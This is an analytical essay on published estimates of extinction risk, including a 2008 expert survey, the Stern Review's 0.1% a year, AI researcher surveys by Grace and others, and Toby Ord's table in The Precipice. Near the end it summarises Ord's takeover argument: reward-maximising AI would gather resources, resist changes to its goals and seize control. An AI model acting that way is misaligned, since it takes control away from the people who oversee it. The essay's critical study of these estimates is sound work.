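Extinction makes up the largest share of estimated billion-death disasters for AI and nanotechnology, which had no record of harm on this scale, and the smallest share for natural pandemics, which have the longest record. The new technologies may be more likely to kill everyone, but respondents also had little evidence to constrain their guesses about them. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for the highest estimated risk of extinction, whereas a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk from nanotechnology at only 0.01% over a century, according to Aird. That figure covered permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the gap between the two estimates for extinction alone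 is even wider.

The low figure for nuclear terrorism had support from William Potter, a specialist in the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), he told a workshop in Oxford the day after the conference that it was implausible that terrorists could threaten human extinction by nuclear means in the near term, though he took the risk of a crude bomb seriously.

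The answers about war are harder to interpret. The median estimate of extinction risk is 4% for all wars but only 1% for nuclear wars. Respondents presumably expected most wars that kill everyone to involve other weapons, such as engineered diseases or nanotechnology, which have their own rows. Yet the median for nanotechnology weapons is 5%, higher than for all wars. Either some respondents imagined these weapons killing everyone outside a war, perhaps in a terrorist attack, or the two medians reflect the views of different people.

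### Does the 19% fit the separate answers?

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%. If the dangers are independent, multiplying the chances of surviving each gives a slightly lower total:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) = 16.4%

That figure is still too high because it counts nuclear wars twice, in their own row and in the row for all wars. Dropping the nuclear row gives 15.6%. If any war that killed everyone would do so with a weapon listed elsewhere in the table, one should drop the row for all wars instead, which gives 12.9%.

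The remaining gap could be the risk from dangers that were not on the list. Their combined risk would have to be about 3% to bring the total up to 19% if the eight rows do not overlap, and about 7% if the row for all wars adds nothing. Several respondents added climate disasters, resource shortages and "other risks", including ones that nobody could yet specify.

But this calculation treats the medians as if one person had given them all. The median respondent on AI may be someone quite different from the median respondent on pandemics. Medians can add up to less than the median total, as in the earlier example of three people who each fear a different danger. They can also add up to more:

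| Respondent | Danger 1 | Danger 2 | Danger 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| B | 6% | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| C | 0% | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Here the three medians add up to 18%, although everyone puts the total at 12%. The closeness of 17.6% and 19% is therefore weak evidence that the respondents were consistent. Checking their consistency would require each person's full set of answers, but the charts do not show which dots belong to the same person.

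### No total for natural risk

Pandemics were the only natural hazard on the list. Some respondents wrote in asteroids and comets, and the conference had talks on both, but the survey did not ask for the probability of either, or of supervolcanoes. The 0.05% for natural pandemics therefore leaves out other natural risks, and comparing it with the 19% does not show that these experts thought technology hundreds of times as dangerous as nature.

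The respondents probably did think technology was far more dangerous, since technological risks account for so much of the total. The 0.05% estimate is also below the upper limit of about 0.1% a century inferred from the survival record. But estimating the size of the gap between natural and technological risk requires evidence from outside the survey.

The 19% also leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive. Several respondents suggested a totalitarian world government as a further danger, but a permanent dictatorship that killed fewer than a million people would not appear in the table.

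### Blank answers and other cautions

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although a blank might have meant "no chance" rather than "no opinion". Leaving them out could have raised the medians considerably. Suppose ten people receive a question and six of them answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, for a median of 3%. If the four who left it blank meant zero, the true median is 1%. If more than half of the group had left it blank for that reason, the median would be zero.

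The two researchers also mentioned optimism, pessimism and several biases, such as the tendency to judge a danger more likely when it is easy to imagine or when a question describes it in detail. They did not estimate the size of these effects or say whether the effects raised or lowered the 19% figure.

More careful methods were available at the time. The workshop held the day after the conference recommended that governments assess catastrophic risks with prediction markets, peer review and the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Sandberg and Bostrom describe no such steps and call their survey informal. Aird nevertheless gave the 19% a subjective quality weight of 10 in his database, compared with 1 for the estimates of Leslie, Rees and Ord. It is sensible to give a group more weight than an individual, but ten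 times as much is generous when nobody knows how large the group was or how independently its members judged.

### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

The survey's 19% often appears next to 9.5%, the risk per century implied by the Stern Review's extinction probability of 0.1% a year. Bostrom cited the two together in 2013. The second figure is half the first, but Nicholas Stern's team never set out to estimate the risk of extinction, so the two are not estimates of the same thing.

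Economists who compare costs today with benefits in the future usually give the future less weight. One traditional reason is that people prefer good things sooner. Stern thought it unethical to value people's wellbeing less merely because they live later, but he accepted that future people might not exist, so he needed some probability of extinction. At 0.1% a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for 90.5% of the same benefit today, because that is the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it.

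In an online discussion, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, the philosopher Simon Beard, who co-wrote the review of methods, said he thought Stern wanted the highest figure that would not sound alarmist, so that nobody could accuse him of exaggerating the importance of the distant future. Beard pointed out that an annual extinction risk of 0.1% was already high. About 0.8% of the British population dies each year, so extinction would account for more than a tenth of a typical person's risk of death.

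The figure was meant as a background risk, not as the risk from climate change. If "background" meant natural, the figure would be far too high, since 0.1% a year is 14 times the natural extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider almost impossible. It could be right only if people create nearly all the danger. It is also a poor long-range forecast, because at a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly as long as farming has existed.

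### The car-crash comparison of 2016

The Stern figure reached a much larger audience through *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). Researchers at the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. The report was mainly about disasters that kill a tenth of the world's population. It cited both the 2008 survey and the Stern Review, and acknowledged that a reasonable estimate of extinction risk is hard to produce.

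According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016), the report's main text said that the Stern Review had "suggested" an annual extinction risk of 0.1%. A full-page quotation called this an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person's risk of being killed by human extinction was "more than five times" the risk of being killed in a car crash.

An American's chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year is 9.4 times as high, so the arithmetic behind "more than five times" was sound, and even cautious. The comparison depended on the 0.1% figure. At an extinction risk of about 1% a century, the two risks would be equal, and below that a fatal crash would be more likely. The survey's 19%, equivalent to 0.23% a year, would have made extinction more than 20 times as likely as a fatal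 crash. Unlike the 0.1%, the 19% was an actual estimate, but it came from an unknown number of conference guests.

Coverage soon dropped the condition "if this estimate is correct". Meyer's *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), published in The Atlantic on 29 April, stated the comparison as fact in its subtitle. Geier's (2016) *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, published in Fortune on 4 May, also left the condition out of its opening claim. A summary on the website Slashdot, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, attributed the 0.1% estimate to the foundation itself and described it as the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war.

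Another newspaper, the Daily Mail, changed the time horizon. Skeptical Science's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2016) quotes its headline as saying that killer robots, asteroids or pandemics could wipe out humanity within five years. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the report's authors, had told The Atlantic that he did not expect any of the disasters to happen in any given ten-year period. Gizmodo explained more carefully that the report's global catastrophes were different from extinction.

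A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had only assumed the 0.1%. The Global Priorities Project accepted the criticism, published a correction that linked to it, and asked The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine did so, but its correction gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction a year, which is ten times too high. The bioethics website BioEdge reported that the experts were "eating humble pie", but still presented 9.5% a century as the result of their own calculations.

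Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, compares the episode to one in 2004, when a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran some assumptions about a flu pandemic through a computer program and got a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which the media reported as the agency's prediction. He thinks the mistake did little harm to the 2016 report's main argument, that people should prepare for unlikely disasters just as they wear seat belts. That argument doesn't depend on the 0.1% figure, but the claim that made the news, that extinction is a bigger threat to a typical person than a car crash, does.

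People kept using the numbers together after the correction. The person who started the discussion in which Beard commented had been telling people that the risk of extinction by 2100 was about 10%, or 5–19%, citing the survey and the Stern Review. He also cited a 2018 Vox article that gave the same range, but he could not find the source of its 5%. Aird left the Stern figure out of his database because it "was not actually meant as an estimate". *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later essay, still says that the Stern Review "estimated" the probability of extinction at 0.1% a year.

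## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its repeats

At the 2008 Oxford conference, the median respondent gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but nobody reported how many respondents worked on AI. Several later surveys went to AI researchers. The best known are the four that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the three with published results, the median answer to the main question about risk is also 5%, but that question has no deadline and covers more than extinction.

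### Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13

Grace's main question about risk closely follows one from an earlier poll. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) contacted 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents to assume that it would exist one day. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

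| Group | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

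About two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these people gave the highest answers. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%. The overall figure of 18% therefore depends heavily on which groups the two men chose and how willing each group was to reply.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they wrote again to 28 people who had not replied. Only three answered, and the paper compares their views with those of other respondents on when such machines would arrive, but not on how dangerous they would be.

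Müller and Bostrom cite an earlier poll, from the early 1970s, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### The 2016 survey

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed everyone who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, rather than choosing groups by hand. They contacted 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) responded. They offered payment for the survey, which took about 12 minutes, and did not mention its content in the invitation.

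They also used a stricter definition. High-level machine intelligence now meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", so doing most professions as well as a typical person would not be enough. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them for it.

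Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity:

| Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

The medians add up to only 80%, even though each person's answers added up to 100%, because the medians of separate answers don't have to sum to 100%. The typical researcher was more optimistic than pessimistic, since the median for an extremely good outcome was four times the median for an extremely bad one.

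### What the 5% refers to

The 5% is conditional on somebody building such machines. It also has no end date. The question asks about the effect "in the long run", so an extremely bad outcome two centuries after the machines arrive would count.

The "e.g." makes extinction only an example of the category, so a respondent could also have included a permanent dictatorship or any other outcome that seemed comparably bad. Müller and Bostrom had labeled the worst outcome "existential catastrophe", a technical term with a definition. Grace and her colleagues replaced it with an example that is easy to understand but leaves the limits of the category open.

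An invented respondent shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose she answers 5%, thinks there is a 70% chance that the machines arrive this century, and thinks that half of the extremely bad outcomes would involve extinction. Her estimate for extinction caused by machines built this century is

5% × 70% × 50% = 1.75%

Her figure for extinction by 2100 would be lower still, since some of those extinctions would happen after 2100. The survey had no question about what share of the bad outcomes would be extinction, so nobody can do this calculation for the actual respondents.

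### The repeats of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Grace's team sent a very similar survey to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences the year before. In October 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every researcher whose email address they could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they reached 18,459 working addresses. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so they offered $50 to everyone, and 2,778 people took part.

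A peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 and covers both repeats.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being possible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
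| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median stayed at 5%, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell by about a third, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell by about a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so opinion can shift quite a lot without changing the median.

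The new conferences do not seem to explain the fall, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

The expected date of the machines' arrival moved 13 years closer in a single year, while the median risk estimate stayed the same. These results are consistent because the risk question assumes the machines will arrive and sets no deadline for the harm, so an earlier arrival need not change the answer. Respondents might have raised their estimates because there was less time to prepare, but the mean estimate fell.

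The means also allow a fairer comparison with the earlier poll, since Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean and Grace's 5% is a median. The 2023 mean of 9% is close to the 6% and 8% that the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gave a decade before, though the match may be partly luck because the definitions differ.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put nearly the same question to authors from the same two conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people contacted took part, and that the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The 5% is therefore less stable than Grace's own surveys suggest, although 2% and 5% are not far apart for a guess of this kind.

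Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that its results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have been published. There is some newer evidence about researchers' attitudes, but not about their probability estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to show how much opinion has changed.

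### Three wordings of the extinction question

Because "extremely bad" is vague, the 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions in 2023, and each respondent received one of them at random. Grace and colleagues give these results:

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
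|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing this "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These shares and the 38% on the five-outcome question are the source of the often-quoted finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

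These wordings do not include the five-outcome question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so the answers are closer to an overall estimate of the risk from AI. The version with a 100-year limit is the easiest to compare with estimates such as Bostrom's or Rees's, though it still combines extinction with disempowerment.

The second version of the question should have received a lower probability than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random samples of this size should agree more closely. The results were similar in 2022 (medians of 5% and 10%), so the gap is probably not chance. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, one of the biases that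 Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about in 2008.

The time limit made little difference. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean estimate from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

The mismatch with the five-outcome question, which nearly everyone also answered, is larger. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% on that question, compared with nearly 17% across the three extinction wordings. The first figure should be higher, because extinction and disempowerment are only some of the possible extremely bad outcomes, and the extinction questions are not conditional on high-level machine intelligence being built. Some respondents may have feared AI that falls short of high-level machine intelligence, or may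 have thought that disempowerment would not be so bad. The format probably matters too, because dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for each than estimating one outcome alone.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 mostly reduced the results to one claim, that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace warned against this simplification in October 2025, when she answered the main criticisms of her surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Several respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

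### Did worried researchers respond more often?

About 85% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. If those who fear AI were more willing to answer, the results would overstate the field's concern. An extreme case shows how self-selection can raise estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question. It attributes the difference from the survey's result partly to the audience having chosen to come.

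Grace replies that most people could not have known what the survey was about before they opened it. The 2023 invitation described its topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. She also considers a 15% response rate normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys suggests that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited.

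Her best evidence is that respondents who had talked about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. Committed worriers therefore cannot be the reason the median is as high as 5%.

Familiarity may still make a difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Grace and colleagues likewise report that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. Both findings are compatible with equal medians, again because so many people choose the same round numbers.

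Some sceptics probably chose not to take the survey. In 2024 Grace asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 explained, and two of them said they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as support for campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to estimate how common this is.

In 2023, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. If roughly 52% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for the whole group would fall below 5%. That isn't a big difference between the two groups, so the 5% median is sensitive to non-response bias. But it would probably fall only to 3% or 4%. For it to be close to zero, non-respondents would have to think very differently from respondents.

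Uneven participation could have biased the estimates in either direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate in 2023 and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher, so more responses from them would have raised the overall estimates.

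Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who had ignored her own invitation, told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people because they get less email. The 2016 data support her guess. Grace and colleagues found that respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field and had about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for a sample of non-respondents. The paper calls these differences small, though they seem larger than that. But they may not matter much for the risk estimates, because in the 2023 survey seniority had little effect on the probability that people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

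Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have answered differently, but the survey measured opinion at large technical conferences, and adding a few hundred people from a specialised field would have changed the median very little.

### Skipped questions and unfinished surveys

To keep the 2023 survey short, the software showed each of three versions of the question to a random part of the sample. Some critics wrongly concluded that most people had skipped the version about the next 100 years, because only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered it. The three versions together received 2,637 answers, or 95% of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts.

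Few people dropped out of the 2023 survey either, with 95% finishing it. Grace calculated that the median would still be 5% in the worst case, where everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was less worried than everyone who answered it.

The same defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of those who started the survey finished it. If the 202 people who stopped early were all less worried than the 536 who finished, the median for everyone who started would be the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers. There is no evidence that they were all less worried, but the larger 2023 survey is better evidence on this point.

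### Funders and affiliations

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI dislike the movement's focus on existential risk because they think it leads to the neglect of other problems.

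Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. Much of the survey's money went to the respondents. She writes that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to thank the funders. Her answer does not rule out a subtler influence, since people who already worry about existential risk are more likely both to run such a survey and to fund one. But anyone can check the work, because the team published its questions and anonymised data and registered its analysis plan in advance.

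Researchers might also decide whether to respond based on the organizations named in the invitation. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group known for its warnings about AI) and none at all. The different logos all got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more replies.

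### Leading questions

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it.

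Dietterich is right about the assumption in the five-outcome question, and anyone who quotes the 5% without stating it is misusing the figure. But the assumption cannot explain the high estimates, because the three versions of the extinction question omit it and their medians are at least as high.

It is harder to tell whether the survey plants the idea of extinction. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The five-outcome question also has two good outcomes and two bad ones. Respondents could enter 0%, and more than a third did so for at least one of the two extremes. Still, a person who has never considered whether AI might end humanity may write 5% simply because fellow scientists present it as a serious possibility in a survey. Van Erven's complaint adds to this doubt,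 since people asked for a number without a mechanism have little to reason from.

Grace replied to these criticisms in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that they should be asked in at least one survey. Dietterich would rather see money spent on careful analysis of each risk, because he doubts that survey respondents do such analysis. Grace largely agrees about the quality of the answers. She thinks people should treat them as rough estimates, and that their main value is to disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

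### Inconsistent answers about timing

The surveys' questions about dates give the clearest sign that respondents' numbers are unreliable. Grace's team asked when machines could do every task, and also asked some people when machines could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. In the 2023 forecasts, machines had an even chance of doing every task by 2047 but did not have an even chance of doing every occupation until 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

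The wording of a question can have a very large effect when the probabilities are small. AI Impacts reports that in 2016 the median chance given for reaching the milestone within 20 years was 10% among people asked about tasks and 0.01% among people asked about occupations. These medians differ by a factor of a thousand, although the two questions described almost the same event.

Grace lists sensitivity to wording first among the surveys' weaknesses. To address it, her team asks questions in several ways and publishes all the results. The risk estimates varied less with wording than the predicted dates did, with medians between 5% and 10%. However, the wordings of the risk question were similar, and all of them asked for a percentage. Asking for odds of "1 in X" might have changed the answers much more, as it did in an experiment with members of the public.

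### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* but did not ask them for probabilities. In response to an open question about the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, read and labelled the 3,718 answers by hand. These are some of the shares that Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports:

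| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| No concern at all | 1.4% |

Some related fears are in other categories. "Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, and another 1.0% of answers were about people losing their agency or sense of purpose. Even with both added, the total is at most 8.4%, and it may be lower because some answers received more than one label.

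Karanam's full title adds that the survey "suggests not", which goes further than the data. Asking people what worries them most does not show how likely they think their other worries are. Even if every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, the share who named it as their main worry could be close to zero, because they might be much more troubled by misinformation that is already spreading.

Grace's own respondents answered both kinds of question, and their answers show that the two results are compatible. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible effects of AI deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. More than half also thought that people's fears about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings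 of the research. Yet the median probability respondents gave for extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

The London survey has weaknesses too. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4% and criticises its choice of whom to contact. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a low response rate does leave more room for bias in either direction. Researchers tired of hearing about extinction, for example, may have welcomed the chance to say that something else worries them more.

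## Toby Ord's table of risks for the next century

The 2008 survey did not ask about asteroids or volcanoes, and Grace's surveys covered only AI, so neither can show how natural and technological risks compare. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who worked with Bostrom and Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute, put both kinds of risk into one table in *The Precipice* (2020). It gives his own estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

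| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
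| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

"Unaligned" AI is AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord counts natural pandemics among the anthropogenic risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread.

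### What the 1 in 6 covers

The total in Ord's table includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, and the table has no separate figure for extinction. People often quote the total as the chance of extinction alone. ScienceAlert reports the figure correctly but introduces *The Precipice* as a book about "the risk of human extinction".

Ord meant the numbers to show only the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total would be about 6% if all the anthropogenic estimates were three times too high, and about 47% if they were all three times too low.

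In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird found even this range surprisingly narrow for the topic. A reader replied that a factor of about three is the largest error that rounding to the nearest power of ten can introduce. That may explain where the factor came from, but rounding is a small part of the uncertainty. Aird's database also lists an estimate from about the same time by Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped Ord found effective altruism. MacAskill put existential risk in the 21st century at 1%, a seventeenth of Ord's figure, which covers a slightly longer period.

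### Evidence for the natural risks

For natural risks, Ord had evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion. He, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had calculated that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870 per century. Ord's own estimate of the total natural risk is less than a tenth of that limit.

Supervolcanoes account for 99% of Ord's total for natural risks. If an eruption of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years, his estimate implies that about one in 60 would cause an existential catastrophe. If the interval is 1.1 million years, the risk this century would be 1 in 11,000, slightly below his estimate, even if every such eruption caused one. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid over 1 km across hits the Earth this century is about 1 in 110,000. Ord's figure for asteroids therefore implies that about one such impact in nine would cause an existential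 catastrophe.

The survival record is much weaker evidence about permanent collapse than about extinction, as Ord acknowledges. Farming societies have existed for only about 10,000 years. By the formula for something that has never failed, that record is compatible with natural disasters having up to a 3% chance per century of ending civilisation for good. Ord's much lower figure therefore also depends on how rare the largest disasters are and how well he expects survivors to recover.

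### How Ord reached 1 in 10 for AI

Ord starts with the chance that someone will build AI agents that can outperform humans at almost every task within the century. He puts this at about one in two, which he describes as the overall view of the expert community. His estimate of 1 in 10 therefore implies a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if such agents are built:

1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Ord takes the second step seriously because humans control their own future through their mental abilities, so they should expect to lose that control to more capable machines unless they have a very good plan for keeping it. He focuses on agents that learn by maximising a reward. Such an agent would have reasons to gather resources and to resist changes to its goals, and researchers did not know how to express human values as a reward. Ord admits that the case is "far from watertight". It gives a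 reason to think a catastrophe is possible, but the one in five estimate is his own judgement.

The first factor is also uncertain. Ord says in a note that the date for an even chance in Grace's 2016 survey was 2061 when respondents were asked about every task, but 2138 when they were asked about every occupation. The later date falls after the end of his hundred-year period, so using it would make the first factor less than one half.

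Ord argues that someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 doesn't disagree with him as much as it seems. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 multiplies the odds by 11, so it requires evidence 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. He also thinks either figure would make AI a global priority. But the total risk falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 10 if the risk from AI is 1 in 100.

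It isn't clear which AI disasters Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes. He mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI. Aird points out that if the estimate leaves out the last two, Ord's figure for all existential risk from AI should be higher than 1 in 10.

### Engineered pandemics and the risks without a name

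Ord doesn't give even a two-step calculation for engineered pandemics. He discusses laboratory leaks, including from the kind of influenza research that worried Rees, and then biological weapons. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and plague. Ord knows of no attempt to create a pathogen that could threaten all of humanity, but he thinks the logic of deterrence could lead a state to try.

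Like Rees, Ord worries that small groups will misuse biotechnology as it becomes cheaper and more widely available. The cost of sequencing a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. Biological weapons have killed relatively few people so far, but Ord argues that past attacks may understate the danger because the death tolls may follow a power law, in which rare, enormous events account for most of the deaths.

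All this suggests that the risk is growing, but not that it is 1 in 30. Ord writes that his estimates "aren't simply an encapsulation" of the arguments in his chapters, because he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but readers can't check how he got from the evidence to the number. His figure for engineered pandemics is 333 times his figure for natural ones, while the medians in the 2008 survey differed by a factor of 40.

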